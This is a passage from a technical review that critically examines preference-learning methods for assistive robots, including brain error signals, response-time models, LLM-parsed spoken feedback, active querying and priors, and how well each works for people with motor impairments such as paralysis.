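These accuracies are hard to interpret. Participants accepted roughly 84% of the motions in the learning phase, so a decoder that never reported an error would also score about 84%, unless the score counts accepted and rejected motions equally. The fall in corrections was measured against random paths, not against a robot that gave every motion the same weight, so it doesn't show how much the brain signal contributed. The link between poor decoding and more corrections is better evidence that the signal mattered. But it comes from only 13 people, and a decoder that misses many errors would score worse for anyone who corrected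 the arm more often.

The method also depends on hand movements that its intended users may not be able to make. During calibration, the researchers used joystick releases to identify which motions contained an error and when it occurred. In a separate test, six people watched the arm while someone else held the joystick, then rated each motion. Their brain responses to the motions they disliked were similar to their responses when they used the joystick themselves, with a correlation of 0.87, so the hand movement probably doesn't explain the signal. But the researchers used each person's usual release time to find the signal in these recordings, and someone who can't hold a joystick has no release time. The researchers suggest that an eye tracker could replace the joystick for choosing targets, but calibrating the decoder would still require another way to identify the motions the person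 disliked.

### Smaller signals after a spinal cord injury

*Differences in Characteristics of Error-Related Potentials Between Individuals With Spinal Cord Injury* (Keyl, Schneiders and colleagues, 2019) compared 11 people with spinal cord injuries with 11 able-bodied people of the same sex and a similar age. Participants followed on-screen instructions to move one shoulder up or forward, and a joystick attached to the shoulder recorded the movement. The screen then showed which movement the joystick had supposedly registered. In half the runs, the researchers set in advance how often this feedback would be wrong, so that both groups saw the same number of errors.

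The error-related potentials had a similar shape in both groups but were smaller in people with spinal cord injuries. At the main electrode, the late positive wave averaged 1.29 microvolts in the injured group and 2.79 in the control group. The negative wave before it averaged −0.27 microvolts in the injured group and −1.55 in the control group, and in the injured group it was not clearly different from the response to correct feedback. Responses to correct feedback did not differ significantly between the groups, which suggests the difference is specific to errors.

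Nine of the 11 people with injuries took medication that acts on the nervous system. The researchers found no sign that this explained the smaller signals, but they had only two unmedicated people for comparison. They averaged many responses and did not test whether a decoder could recognise individual ones, but they expect smaller signals to make automatic error correction less effective.

Usama, Niazi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Trial Classification of Error-Related Potentials in People with Motor Disabilities*, did test single responses. Their participants attempted or imagined movements of a wrist or ankle, and a screen showed a green tick or a red cross, supposedly to indicate whether a computer had recognised the movement from their brain activity. In fact, the computer recognised nothing and showed a cross 30% of the time. The decoders distinguished the responses to ticks and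 crosses with these average accuracies:

| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebral palsy | 10 | 84% |
| Amputation | 8 | 87% |
| Stroke | 25 | 85% |

These figures are similar to those from studies of able-bodied people, although this study had no able-bodied group of its own. The researchers analysed the recordings afterwards and first discarded the noisiest ones, about 60 to 70 per person on average. They acknowledge that live decoding may be less accurate.

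The decoders may have learned to detect the brain's responses to two different pictures as well as the ErrP, because errors always came with a red cross and correct results with a green tick. Electrodes over the visual areas at the back of the head were enough for 78% accuracy in the group with cerebral palsy. Usama and colleagues think this is because the ErrP spreads widely across the scalp. In the spinal cord study, Keyl and colleagues reduced the problem by recording each person's response to the symbols beforehand and subtracting it.

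Other conditions may affect the signal less than a spinal cord injury does. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe a 2012 study of a brain-controlled typing system with six users, five with ALS and one with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The users with ALS had ErrPs similar to those of healthy people. Automatic correction with ErrPs let the six users convey 0.37 more bits per selection. The gain was 0.73 bits for able-bodied people of similar age and 0.44 bits for a younger able-bodied group. Impairment therefore doesn't rule out learning from ErrPs, but a decoder that works well for one group may miss many more errors in another.

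### When a missed error counts as approval

Suppose a robot makes 100 motions and the user dislikes 40 of them. A decoder that detects 80% of her ErrPs would record 8 of the disliked motions as acceptable, while one that detects only 40% would record 24 that way.

A decoder's detection rate could fall from 80% to 40% for a person whose brain error signals are weaker than those of the people it was trained on. For example, a decoder might give each recording a score and report an error if the score is above 1.34. Scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around their average. For the people the decoder was trained on, the average is 0 after a motion they accept and 2.18 after one they dislike, so it catches 80% of errors and raises a false alarm for 9% of accepted motions.

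If a woman's error signal were half as strong, which is close to the difference that Keyl and colleagues found, her average score after a disliked motion would be 1.09, and the same decoder would catch only 40% of these motions. False alarms would stay at 9% because her scores after accepted motions are the same as everyone else's. Calibrating the decoder to her would move the threshold to 0.545, halfway between her two averages. The decoder would then catch 71% of the motions she dislikes but raise a false alarm for 29% of those she accepts.

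| Decoder and user | Disliked motions recorded as acceptable (of 40) | Liked motions recorded as errors (of 60) | Motions she seems to accept (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on others, typical signal | 8 | 5 | 63 |
| Trained on others, half-strength signal | 24 | 5 | 79 |
| Calibrated to the half-strength signal | 12 | 18 | 54 |

For the woman with the weaker signal, both decoders make about 30 mistakes in 100 motions. The decoder trained on other people mostly records approval where there was none, a structured distortion that makes her seem much easier to please than she is. The calibrated decoder is equally likely to misread a motion she likes and one she dislikes, so its mistakes act as random noise, and their main effect is that the robot learns less from each motion.

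The example assumes that only her error signal is unusual. If her ordinary brain activity also differed from other people's, a decoder trained on their data could raise too many false alarms instead.

Even a decoder calibrated to its user can miss errors much more often than it mislabels correct actions. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017), a robotic arm learned which action each of a person's hand gestures meant. The arm received a reward of 1 if the decoder found no ErrP after an action and 0 if it found one, so any mistake the decoder missed earned the full reward. Seven people used a real arm, with decoders trained on their own brain activity. Average accuracy was 90%, counting errors and correct actions equally. But the decoder caught only three of six errors for one person and four of seven for another, while it correctly passed 96%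 and 89% of their correct actions.

With so few errors, those two detection rates are very uncertain, but the imbalance is common. Chavarriaga and his co-authors note that decoders often recognise correct actions better than errors, perhaps because the training data contain few errors. In the gesture study, each person's training data held 40 errors and 320 correct actions. To try to prevent false approvals, the researchers ran the decoder on two overlapping stretches of each recording and rewarded the arm only if the decoder found no ErrP in either. The arm chose the right action about 92% of the time, but it made more mistakes with people whose ErrPs the decoder missed more often.

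### Decoders without personal calibration

Calibration can be hard on the people who need it most. Sessions in the study by Usama and her colleagues lasted 100 to 180 minutes. In earlier work with stroke patients, the same type of decoder transferred poorly between people and between days, so a user might have to recalibrate it each time. Researchers have therefore tried training decoders on other people's data and using them without personal calibration.

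Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested this with a simulated arm that had to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles. They used existing recordings from 12 people who had watched a robot make mistakes, and decoded each person's signals with a network trained on the other 11. The arm's reward combined 1 − P(ErrP) with rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions. Late in training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 0% when it had only the task rewards and penalties and 54% when it had a detailed hand-designed reward.

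The brain signal helped even when a person's decoder was barely better than chance. The researchers take this as a sign that the method is robust. Some of the benefit may instead have come from adding any reward at every step, since 1 − P(ErrP) is never negative. A test with shuffled brain recordings could help separate these explanations.

In a follow-up, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, changed the reward so that it could also be negative:

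total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − P(ErrP))

The number α sets how much the brain signal counts. These are the average results for each value, with standard deviations for the success rate:

| Weight given to the brain signal (α) | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 |
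| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 |

The arm succeeded most often at a weight of 0.3. At 0.5, it succeeded less often than with no brain signal, but it also collided least. Kim, Shin and Jang think that a high weight amplifies the noise in the signal and makes the arm too cautious. But every standard deviation is larger than the biggest difference between two success rates, so the order of the weights may not mean much. In the earlier paper, the highest of three weights, 0.7, worked best. The two papers used different formulas and training lengths, so a designer can't rely on either one to choose a weight.

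Both papers used brain signals recorded in response to a different robot, and nobody watched the simulated arm as it learned. The experiments show that noisy, replayed brain signals can help an arm learn faster, but they can't show that the arm learned what any of the 12 people wanted. Neither paper describes any of these people as having an impairment.

Suppose the decoder in the second formula gives only definite answers for the woman with the half-strength signal. Each motion then earns +0.5 if the decoder reports no error and −0.5 if it reports one, before weighting by α. The decoder trained on other people misses 60% of her errors, so the motions she dislikes would earn an average of +0.10. With the calibrated decoder, they would earn an average of −0.21.

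The robot could still rank the motions correctly from the brain signal alone, since the ones she likes earn +0.41 with the first decoder and +0.21 with the second. But the task reward also counts. If passing close to the glass is quicker and the speed bonus is 0.35 on the same scale, a robot with the first decoder will choose the close path, which she dislikes, while one with the calibrated decoder will keep its distance.

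Chavarriaga and his co-authors describe methods that train the decoder on other people's data and then adapt it with a small amount of the user's. This would shorten calibration if the user's data include enough errors to set the threshold.

### Surprise, attention and involuntary answers

An ErrP shows that something differed from what the person expected, not necessarily that they disliked it. A woman whose robot spills her coffee every morning may stop being surprised by the spills, even though she still dislikes them. She may also be surprised by a detour that she would like the robot to repeat. Usama and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people with motor impairments may expect less of their own performance and so respond less strongly when an attempt fails.

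Frequent mistakes may weaken the signal too. In studies where the machine erred 40% or 50% of the time, ErrPs had a similar shape but were smaller than at lower error rates. If the same holds for an assistive robot, the user's objections will be hardest to decode when the robot is performing worst.

The signal also depends on attention. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviews 13 articles. In one study, people controlled a robotic arm while doing mental arithmetic, and their ErrPs were smaller when the arithmetic was harder. In another, some people became bored while guiding a robot through a virtual maze, and their ErrPs shrank in the second half of the task. Steering by breath or gaze is already demanding, which may also weaken ErrPs. If a robot treats a missing ErrP as approval, its measured approval will rise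 as the user tires, as it would with missing backspaces.

All 13 articles describe laboratory work, with average detection accuracies from 54% to 87.2%. The lowest figure comes from a test with only two people. In most experiments, the researchers made the robot err at random in 20% to 35% of trials. Achanccaray and colleagues point out that errors arising naturally while a robot learns would be closer to real use. At home, such errors would probably become rarer as the robot improved, leaving fewer examples for recalibrating the decoder.

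Kim, Shin and Lee consider it an advantage that ErrPs are involuntary, because a robot can collect feedback without interrupting the person. But a user who corrects mistakes by pressing backspace can choose which ones to report. With an ErrP decoder, the robot may also learn from mistakes she would have let pass, unless she can switch the decoder off. Consenting to wear the electrodes therefore doesn't give her the same control over each piece of feedback as pressing backspace does.

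## Response time read as strength of preference

A machine that asks someone to choose between two options can also record how long she takes to answer. Like an ErrP, this signal requires no extra effort from her, but it doesn't require electrodes. People tend to choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when they like both about equally, so response time could show how strong a preference is, which a single choice cannot. Between 2024 and 2026, several research groups built preference learning methods on this idea.

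These methods could be especially useful for people who can give only a few answers, because the machine learns more from each one. But a person may also answer slowly because her switch is hard to press, and the machine could then mistake a strong preference for a weak one.

### The drift-diffusion model

Most of the methods rely on the drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology of how people choose between two options. It describes a person who gathers noisy evidence about options A and B until she has enough to decide. The evidence starts at zero, and after a time t it is

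evidence = μ × t + random noise

The drift μ is the reward of A minus the reward of B. She picks A if the evidence reaches a boundary at +a, and B if it reaches −a. A larger a describes a more cautious person, who takes longer and chooses more consistently. Her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 2a. If A counts as +1 and B as −1, the model also leads to these formulas:

average choice = tanh(aμ)

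mean decision time = (a ÷ μ) × tanh(aμ)

average choice ÷ mean decision time = μ ÷ a

Tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. The last formula makes timing useful because it lets a learner calculate the reward difference, scaled by the person's caution, from two averages it can record.

This table shows the model's predictions for a person with a = 1. The last column uses formulas from *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) for the precision of each kind of estimate when data are plentiful.

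| Reward difference (μ) | How often she picks A | Mean decision time | Answers needed to measure μ from choices alone, compared with choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.2 times as many |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 times as many |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 7 times as many |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 190 times as many |

Between a difference of 2 and a difference of 4, her choices hardly change, but her decision time halves.

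Response times can also distinguish people whose choices look identical. For example, one person might mildly prefer A and decide carefully (μ = 0.5, a = 2), while another strongly prefers A and decides hastily (μ = 2, a = 0.5). Both pick A 88% of the time, but the first takes 3.05 units of time on average and the second takes 0.19.

All these formulas concern decision time, the time a person spends weighing the options. A recorded response time also includes non-decision time, which the person spends perceiving the question and acting on the choice. For someone who answers with a switch, non-decision time may be most of the total.

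### What timing adds

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used response times to find a person's favourite option within a fixed amount of time. In a linear bandit, each option has features, its reward is a weighted sum of them, and the learner chooses which pair to ask about next. For each pair, their learner divides the average choice by the average decision time, then fits the feature weights to these ratios by linear regression.

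To test the learner, the researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of human choices and response times, then ran the learner on simulated versions of those participants. In all three datasets, the learner picked the wrong favourite less often when it used response times. In separate simulations, response times helped most when preferences were strong, and helped little but didn't make the results worse when preferences were weak.

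Sawarni and colleagues applied the idea to neural-network reward models. In one simulation with 2,000 pairs, they made the simulated person more and more cautious. The squared error of a learner that used only choices rose from 13.1 to 20.2, while their method's error stayed between 9.3 and 10.1.

Response times also improve predictions of real choices between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) trained a model on 100 choices from each person, along with the response times, and predicted 40 more. The model was wrong about 6% of the time and predicted better than one trained on choices alone. Adding response times also changed the inferred preferences, with people estimated to be more patient.

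Response times can also help a learner adapt to people it hasn't seen before. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained a language-model architecture to infer preferences from a few examples, using data from 42 people choosing between food gambles. With 16 examples from an unfamiliar group of participants, it predicted 70.5% of choices correctly when it had response times and 63.1% when it didn't. Their model doesn't account for non-decision time, so it treats any delay as part of the decision.

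Response times may even make it possible to recover the average preference when annotators disagree. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A by 1 and 40% prefer B by 4, all with a = 1. About 53% of their answers favour A, although the average reward difference favours B by 1. Collecting more choices without response times won't reveal this. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that adding response times can, even if every annotator is anonymous and answers only once. Their method turns each time into a weight, positive if the annotator chose A and negative if they chose B, so that the weights average out to the true mean difference.

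The method was tested on 98 people's choices between payments, by measuring how closely its estimate pointed in the same direction as the average of the individual preferences. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it reached about 0.998 with 5,000 choices, while estimates from choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The gain is consistent with the theory but small, because the estimates from choices alone were already close.

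### Three extra units of movement time

If a person with a = 1 prefers A by 1, her average choice and mean decision time are both 0.76, so the ratio gives the correct answer of 1. If pressing her switch takes three more units of time and the learner doesn't account for this, it will calculate 0.76 ÷ 3.76 = 0.20. It still infers that she prefers A, but underestimates the strength of her preference by 80%.

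The delay shrinks the estimates of strong preferences most. Differences of 1, 2 and 4 become 0.20, 0.28 and 0.31. No estimate can exceed 0.33, because the average choice can't be more than 1 and the average time can't be less than 3. If every estimate shrank by the same proportion, the delay would hardly matter to a robot that served only her.

Suppose keeping the arm away from her face is worth 4 to her, while finishing sooner and putting the cup closer are worth 1 each. A robot that learned these values separately would add its learned values for the two conveniences to get 0.40, compare this with 0.31 for distance from her face, and move the arm close to her face. Learning from choices alone would eventually prevent this mistake, but it would take thousands of answers, because she would choose against a preference of 4 only about once in 3,000 comparisons.

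The delay can also make the hasty person with the strong preference look like the careful person with the mild one. When she uses the slow switch, the hasty person takes 3.19 units on average to answer. The careful person, whose preference is a quarter as strong, takes 3.05 units without any delay.

Li, Zhang and colleagues found that their learner did about as well with full response times as with decision times. However, it only had to find the favourite option, and a constant delay often doesn't change which option ranks first. The result also depends on how long the delay is relative to the decision, and in this example the delay is about four times as long. The real response times in all these studies come from tasks such as choosing foods, payments or chatbot answers, so we can't infer much from them about how well the methods would work for someone whose response time is mostly movement.

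Li, Zhang and their co-authors say their method could improve accessibility for people with disabilities but could also create bias against people who respond slowly. Their time limit could add to that bias, because the switch user takes 3.76 units per answer instead of 0.76, so the learner gets only about a fifth as many answers before it has to recommend something.

### Delays that depend on where an option sits

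Some people who can operate only one switch choose by scanning, which means pressing the switch when the interface highlights the option they want, as with the scrolling menu in one of the sip-and-puff studies. Options further down the list therefore take longer to choose.

Suppose the interface highlights the first option before the second, so that choosing the first adds no delay and choosing the second adds three units. If a woman with a = 1 prefers the first option by 1, the learner estimates her preference as 0.68. If she prefers the second by 1, the estimate is 0.22, about a third as large.

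This can reverse a ranking. For example, she might compare two new routes for the arm, X and Y, with its usual route, and prefer X to the usual route by 2 and Y by 1. If X is always second on the screen and Y is always first, the learner estimates 0.28 for X and 0.68 for Y, so it ranks Y above X. With a constant delay of three units, the estimates would have been 0.28 and 0.20, which are too low but in the right order.

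Shuffling the positions, as with the faulty switch, would restore the order, with estimates of 0.49 for X and 0.34 for Y.

The designer could instead subtract the waiting time, since the interface records when it highlights each option. But the person may make up her mind while she waits. If the highlight reaches her choice at three units, she presses then whether she decided after half a unit or after two and a half, so the interface records the same time in both cases. If she misses the highlight and has to wait for the next pass, the learner may wrongly count the extra wait as hesitation.

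### Subtracting the movement time

When the delay is constant, a designer can measure it and subtract it from the response time. In their main method, Li, Zhang and their co-authors treat each person's non-decision time as constant and known in advance. A designer could measure it with prompted answers that leave the person nothing to decide, like the prompted breaths in the sip-and-puff tests.

The measurement would have to be accurate, because a small error in a long movement time can be large compared with the decision time. The estimate for the switch user rises only to 0.60 if the designer subtracts 2.5 units instead of three, but to 2.9 if the designer subtracts 3.5. A movement time measured in the morning could be wrong by half a unit once she is tired.

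Echenique and colleagues (2026) show how to estimate the delay from response times, but only if it is the same for everyone. Their estimate depends mainly on the fastest answers, so in a group with different delays it would tend towards the shortest one and leave most of a switch user's movement time in their response times. With a = 1, an answer after 0.25 units gets a weight of 3.0, while the same answer three units later gets almost none, so slow switch users would barely affect the average.

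The method also assumes that everyone is equally cautious. Someone who finds mistakes hard to correct may wait for more evidence before answering, and so have a larger a. Echenique and colleagues prove that when caution varies, their estimate of a converges to the lowest value in the group, and call such variation "not harmless". They suggest estimating a separately for each known group, such as the users of each annotation interface. This would help if people with the same interface were similar, but two people with the same switch can differ a great deal in speed and caution.

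### Comparing a person only with herself

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares response times only within each annotator's answers. It sorts these answers from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger reward differences to the faster ones. A constant delay in one person's response times does no harm because it leaves their order unchanged.

In simulations where annotators worked at different speeds, the method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry learner while using 61% to 83% of the data. But real response times didn't help on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers. The researchers suggest that the times were a poor guide because annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference and give reasons. When the researchers instead ranked the comparisons by how much four annotators agreed, the score on a separate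 benchmark rose by 3 percentage points, so the ranking method can work with a better signal. The effort of pressing a switch might also hide the link between response time and preference.

The method still assumes that, within one person's answers, slower ones reflect weaker preferences. For the switch user, the mean decision times for preferences of 1 and 2 differ by only 0.28 units. If the timing of her presses varies by half a unit, the method will put many pairs in the wrong order. If she slows down as she tires, her preferences on later questions will appear weaker than they are.

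Kaufmann and colleagues allow finer groups, for example by session, and a designer could also group answers by their position in a scan. However, each split leaves fewer answers to rank within each group. In a group with only one answer, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry and response time adds no information. This could often happen with someone who can give only a few answers.

### A loss function that tolerates some timing errors

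Sawarni and colleagues designed their training objective to tolerate errors in the learner's prediction of how long a question takes on average. The learner first makes a rough estimate of the reward difference from choices alone, then uses it to correct for the gap between recorded and predicted times. For a single question with a = 1, the result is

estimate = (average choice − (average recorded time − predicted time) × first estimate) ÷ predicted time

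If the recorded times contain no delay and the first estimate is 1, the switch user's result is 1 whatever the predicted time. An unmodelled delay is a different kind of error because it changes the recorded times. If the learner has fitted its prediction to those times, the predicted and recorded times are both 3.76 and the result is again 0.20.

Sawarni and colleagues state that a small error in the assumed delay has only a second-order effect, so halving the error should cut its effect to about a quarter. In this example, halving the unmodelled delay from 0.1 to 0.05 only halves the effect, from a 12% reduction in the estimate to a 6% reduction.

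They also offer a version that calculates the predicted time from the first estimate. For the switch user, the predicted time is 0.76, and the formula gives (0.76 − 3 × 1) ÷ 0.76 = −2.9. The learner would conclude that she strongly prefers B, even though its first estimate, based only on her choices, was correct. If the first estimate is correct, the preference reverses whenever the unmodelled delay is longer than the mean decision time. People decide fastest when their preferences are strongest, so as the delay grows, her strongest preferences reverse first.

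## People with paralysis: pairwise comparisons against spoken feedback

Response times make each comparison more informative, but the machine must still infer why the person chose one option over the other. A person who can speak can explain the reason. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, tested whether people with paralysis find it less tiring to teach a robot by commenting on what it does than by comparing pairs of options.

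The ten participants had paralysis in their arms and legs from conditions such as ALS and spinal cord injury, and their average age was 45. They averaged 48 out of 91 on a standard measure of physical independence, but scored close to the maximum for communication and social cognition. They watched videos of a mobile robot fetching items in a kitchen for the user. The robot had three adjustable settings: how fast it moved, how often it gave notifications, and how far it stayed from the person.

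Each participant gave feedback in three ways, in varying order:

| Method | What the participant did | Time | Amount completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose a level for the settings in seven parts of the task | 4 min 10 s on average | All |
| Pairwise comparisons | Picked the better of two configurations, again and again | Stopped at 30 min | About 41 of 153 |
| Free feedback | Commented on each phase of the task in speech or text | 6 min 16 s on average | All |

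There are 153 possible pairs among 18 options. At about 44 seconds per comparison, participants would have needed nearly two hours to finish.

Participants rated free feedback as less demanding than comparisons on every scale of a standard workload survey. They also rated it better than the questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand and perceived performance, but slightly worse on effort and frustration. Shankar and colleagues attribute the worse ratings to one participant who had just done the comparisons and was still exhausted. Without that person, free feedback was rated better on these two scales too, but with only nine people left, this is weak evidence that it is easier than a questionnaire. The researchers also call the reduction in workload significant without reporting a statistical test.

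### From remarks to rules

A robot can't act directly on a remark such as "that scared me, it's too fast!" In pilot tests, converting remarks straight into decision rules caused severe logical errors, so Shankar and colleagues split the conversion into steps.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first receives the person's background and a transcript of the remarks. It goes through the task one phase at a time and sorts the remarks into categories that occupational therapists use to describe a patient's needs and circumstances. For example, a complaint that the robot feels unsafe on the person's left side goes under values and beliefs.

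The model then infers rules, each with a default setting, any exceptions and a reason. In one example from the paper, the robot keeps a medium distance by default but a large one when approaching the person's side, because someone who had a stroke was uncomfortable with the robot in their personal space. Finally, the model turns the rules into decision trees, chains of yes-or-no questions that end in a setting. A conventional robot planner can follow these trees while keeping the robot's movements within safe limits.

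The system repeats the whole process ten times. A second language model, GPT-5.1, scores the results, and the system keeps the set of trees with the highest score. If none of the ten is perfect, it sends them to a person for review.

GPT-5.1 checks only the form of the trees, such as whether every path ends in a valid setting, and is instructed to ignore the clinical reasoning. Suppose the speech recogniser drops a word and turns "it's not too close" into "it's too close". All ten attempts would start from the same wrong transcript, so the winning trees could get a perfect score and still keep the robot too far away. Repetition helps with the language model's random errors, but it can't correct an error made earlier in the feedback channel.

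Two experts checked all 42 inferred rules against the trees and found that every one had carried over correctly. Three occupational therapists then judged the reasoning and safety of the results, and agreed that the trees reflected what participants had asked for without posing physical or practical risks. Most participants agreed that the settings suited them, and they were willing to use the robot.

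The paper's percentages, 93.3% and 90.0% for the therapists and 86.7% for the participants, measure how often raters were within one point of each other on a five-point scale. They don't measure how high the ratings were, so they would have been 100% even if every rater had given the lowest score.

Participants rated the rules before any robot had carried them out. They also didn't rate rules based on someone else's remarks, so the ratings can't show how much personalisation mattered. They might have liked sensible defaults nearly as much.

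### Was it a fair comparison?

The study shows convincingly that 153 comparisons are too many for people with severe paralysis. But a robot that learns from comparisons doesn't normally need to ask about every pair.

Shankar and colleagues chose an exhaustive method because people's preferences can be intransitive, meaning that someone might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Their example, however, isn't intransitive. It describes a person who prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it startles them. This person could consistently rank "fast and talkative" first and "fast and silent" last. To capture such a ranking, a learner only has to score combinations of settings instead of each setting separately.

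If someone's preferences are transitive and they answer without errors, 17 comparisons are enough to find their favourite among 18 options, because each comparison eliminates one. That would take about 12 minutes at the participants' pace. A robot that chose its questions well might need fewer. Ten questions, for example, would take just over seven minutes, about a minute longer than free feedback. Shankar and colleagues say that even choosing questions this way demands too much interaction, but they didn't test it.

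The questionnaire was the fastest method. The researchers' main objection to it is that someone has to write a new one for every robot and situation, which is a bigger problem for a robot with dozens of settings than for one with three. They also point out that people interpret words like "slow" differently.

The researchers did not compare the robot behaviours that the three methods would produce, partly because participants had to stop the pairwise comparisons before the results were complete. The study can therefore show which method participants found least tiring, but not which one captured their wishes best.

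All the participants could speak or type, and the results might be very different for people who can't easily do either. Participants' feedback averaged 73 words, which would take someone typing by gaze at ten words a minute more than seven minutes. The longest response, at 226 words, would take nearly 23 minutes. A questionnaire with options such as "slow", "medium" and "fast" needs only one selection per item, which a person can make with a single switch.

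### Choosing questions a person can answer

In active question selection, the robot uses the answers so far to decide what to ask next. One popular rule, volume removal, picks questions whose answers will rule out as many possibilities as possible. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) show in *Asking Easy Questions* how this can go wrong. If a robot treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely to be the right one, it may ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. This question splits the possibilities in half, but nobody can see the difference between the two speeds. They also prove that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score under this rule.

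They propose choosing questions by information gain instead:

information gain = the robot's uncertainty about the answer − the person's expected uncertainty when answering

Suppose the robot gives even odds to which of two options a person prefers, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. If the options differ by one unit of reward and β is 2, she picks the better one 88% of the time, and her answer provides 0.47 bits. If they differ by only 0.1, she picks the better one 55% of the time, and her answer provides 0.007 bits. A robot that chooses questions by information gain will therefore ask the easier one, which is over 60 times more informative. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports that information gain led to faster learning than volume removal and to fewer wrong answers, especially early on.

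Bıyık and colleagues also let designers set a threshold for how much information each question must provide, based on, for example, the time it takes to answer. The robot stops asking when no question exceeds its threshold. This spares people effort, but the robot will ask fewer questions of someone whose answers are tiring and noisy. If a switch flips 20% of answers at random, a question with two options can provide at most 0.28 bits. If the designer sets the threshold at 0.3 bits, the robot will ask nothing and rely entirely on its prior.

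Under the standard model, a question gets easier to answer as the difference in reward between the options grows. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* that people also give unreliable answers when the options are very different, because they no longer have a common basis for comparing them. In their model, an option is harder to judge the further it is from what the person wants.

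For example, suppose a robot thinks a woman wants it to stop 30 centimetres away, but she really wants 31. The table shows how often she would pick the option closer to 31 under each model, with noise levels chosen for illustration:

| Distances offered | Standard model | Nadagouda and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| 29.9 or 30.1 cm | 52% | 63% |
| 28 or 32 cm | 83% | 85% |
| 20 or 40 cm | 99.97% | 63% |

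A robot using the standard model would ask her to compare 20 and 40 centimetres and treat her answer as almost certain. With Nadagouda and colleagues' model, it would choose values that differ moderately, such as 28 and 32. They tested their method on synthetic data, text summaries and the tuning of a simulated robot, so it still needs testing with people who have motor impairments.

Questions that help a robot learn can also discourage the person answering them. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, point out that a robot choosing questions by information gain shows options that are all mediocre as it gets closer to the right answer, so the person sees no sign that it is learning. Their method offers options that are easy to tell apart and get better over time.

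In simulations with only a few features to learn, this method was less accurate than information gain. But when 14 university students taught a robot arm to hand over objects and a small robot to make gestures, they preferred the method to information gain and one other alternative. Visible progress could matter especially to someone who finds every answer tiring. Dennler and colleagues call for tests with people who use gaze trackers, sip-and-puff devices and voice commands, because these channels have different kinds of noise.

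The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about, such as distance from a laptop. *Asking Smarter Questions* tested this with 12 people, who answered ten questions per task in each condition. Naming the feature before a set of questions improved what the robot learned and reduced participants' workload, but some participants disliked focusing on one feature because they wanted to balance it against others. Participants rated the physical demand of answering questions at 3.8 on average, compared with 31.7 from a separate group who had physically guided a robot's arm.

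### What fills the gap when feedback is scarce

One participant with paralysis gave only four words of feedback. The language model still had to choose a speed, a notification frequency and a distance, so most of those choices must have come from its own assumptions. A learner that uses Bayes' rule also relies on assumptions when feedback is sparse, but we can calculate how much of its conclusion comes from the prior.

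Suppose each answer gives a noisy reading of how far away a person wants a robot to hold her cup. If the prior and the noise both follow bell curves, then after n answers

estimate = n ÷ (n + k) × the average of her answers + k ÷ (n + k) × the prior average

where k is the variance of the noise in her answers divided by the variance of the prior. With a k of 10, five answers count for a third of the estimate and fifty count for 83%. If the variance of the noise doubles, k becomes 20 and five answers count for only a fifth.

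Suppose the designers expect people to want the cup 60 centimetres away, but a woman wants it at 30 because she can't reach any further. If her first five answers average 30, the robot will hold the cup at 50 centimetres when k, the weight given to the designers' expectation, is 10, and at 54 when k is 20. A noisier feedback channel means a larger k, so even if two people give identical answers, the robot will stay closer to the designers' expectation for the person whose channel is noisier.

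There is still a good case for using a prior. Suppose people's preferred distances have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres around 60, and k is 10. With five answers alone, the typical error is 14 centimetres. Adding the prior reduces it to about 8 centimetres, averaged over everyone the prior describes. The prior helps anyone who wants the cup between 40 and 80 centimetres away, which is about 95% of people if the prior is right.

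The woman who wants the cup at 30 centimetres is outside that range, and the prior raises the typical error for her from about 14 centimetres to 21. If the prior came from people who can reach for a cup, many others may also fall outside the range. A designer who isn't sure the prior fits can make it wider. Doubling its standard deviation cuts k from 10 to 2.5, and the robot would then hold her cup at 40 centimetres after five answers.

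A prior can also be useful for some features and misleading for others. The method in *Asking Smarter Questions* keeps what a person's demonstrations showed about the features that person seemed to control well and discards the rest. In simulations, this improved the robot's score by 13% on average after five questions, and by up to 30.8% in one case after four questions.

### Whose expectations the prior holds

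The designer decides what the robot can adjust and what it does by default. In the kitchen study, participants could comment on anything, but the robot could change only its speed, distance and notifications. Someone who disliked the robot blocking her view would have had no setting to change.

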